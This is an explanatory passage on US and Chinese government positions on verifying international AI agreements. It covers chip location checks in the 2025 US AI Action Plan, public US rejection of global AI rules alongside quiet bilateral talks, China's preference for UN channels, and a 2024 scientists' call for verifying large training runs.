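American officials have been much clearer about checking chips than about checking compliance with treaties. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends exploring location verification to ensure that advanced chips "are not in countries of concern". This is a way for the United States to enforce its own export rules, and the plan does not present it as a step toward mutual inspection. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump took a similar position on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

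U.S. officials may be willing to discuss more in private than their public statements suggest. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held an AI dialogue in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Still, a government that publicly opposes international rules has not yet reached the point of arguing about how much inspectors may see.

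Chinese officials speak more warmly of international rules but have not proposed a way to check compliance with them. When asked in September 2026 whether the new dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for testing AI systems and assessing their risks, but it does not propose that countries inspect one another. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains.

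In September 2024 the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, in a statement drafted in Venice. They called for international funds to develop secure, privacy-preserving verification methods. States would first use these methods to check developers' safety claims, and might later use them to check one another's declarations of large training runs. The scientists were not speaking for their governments, and neither the United States nor China took up the idea in its September 2026 statement.
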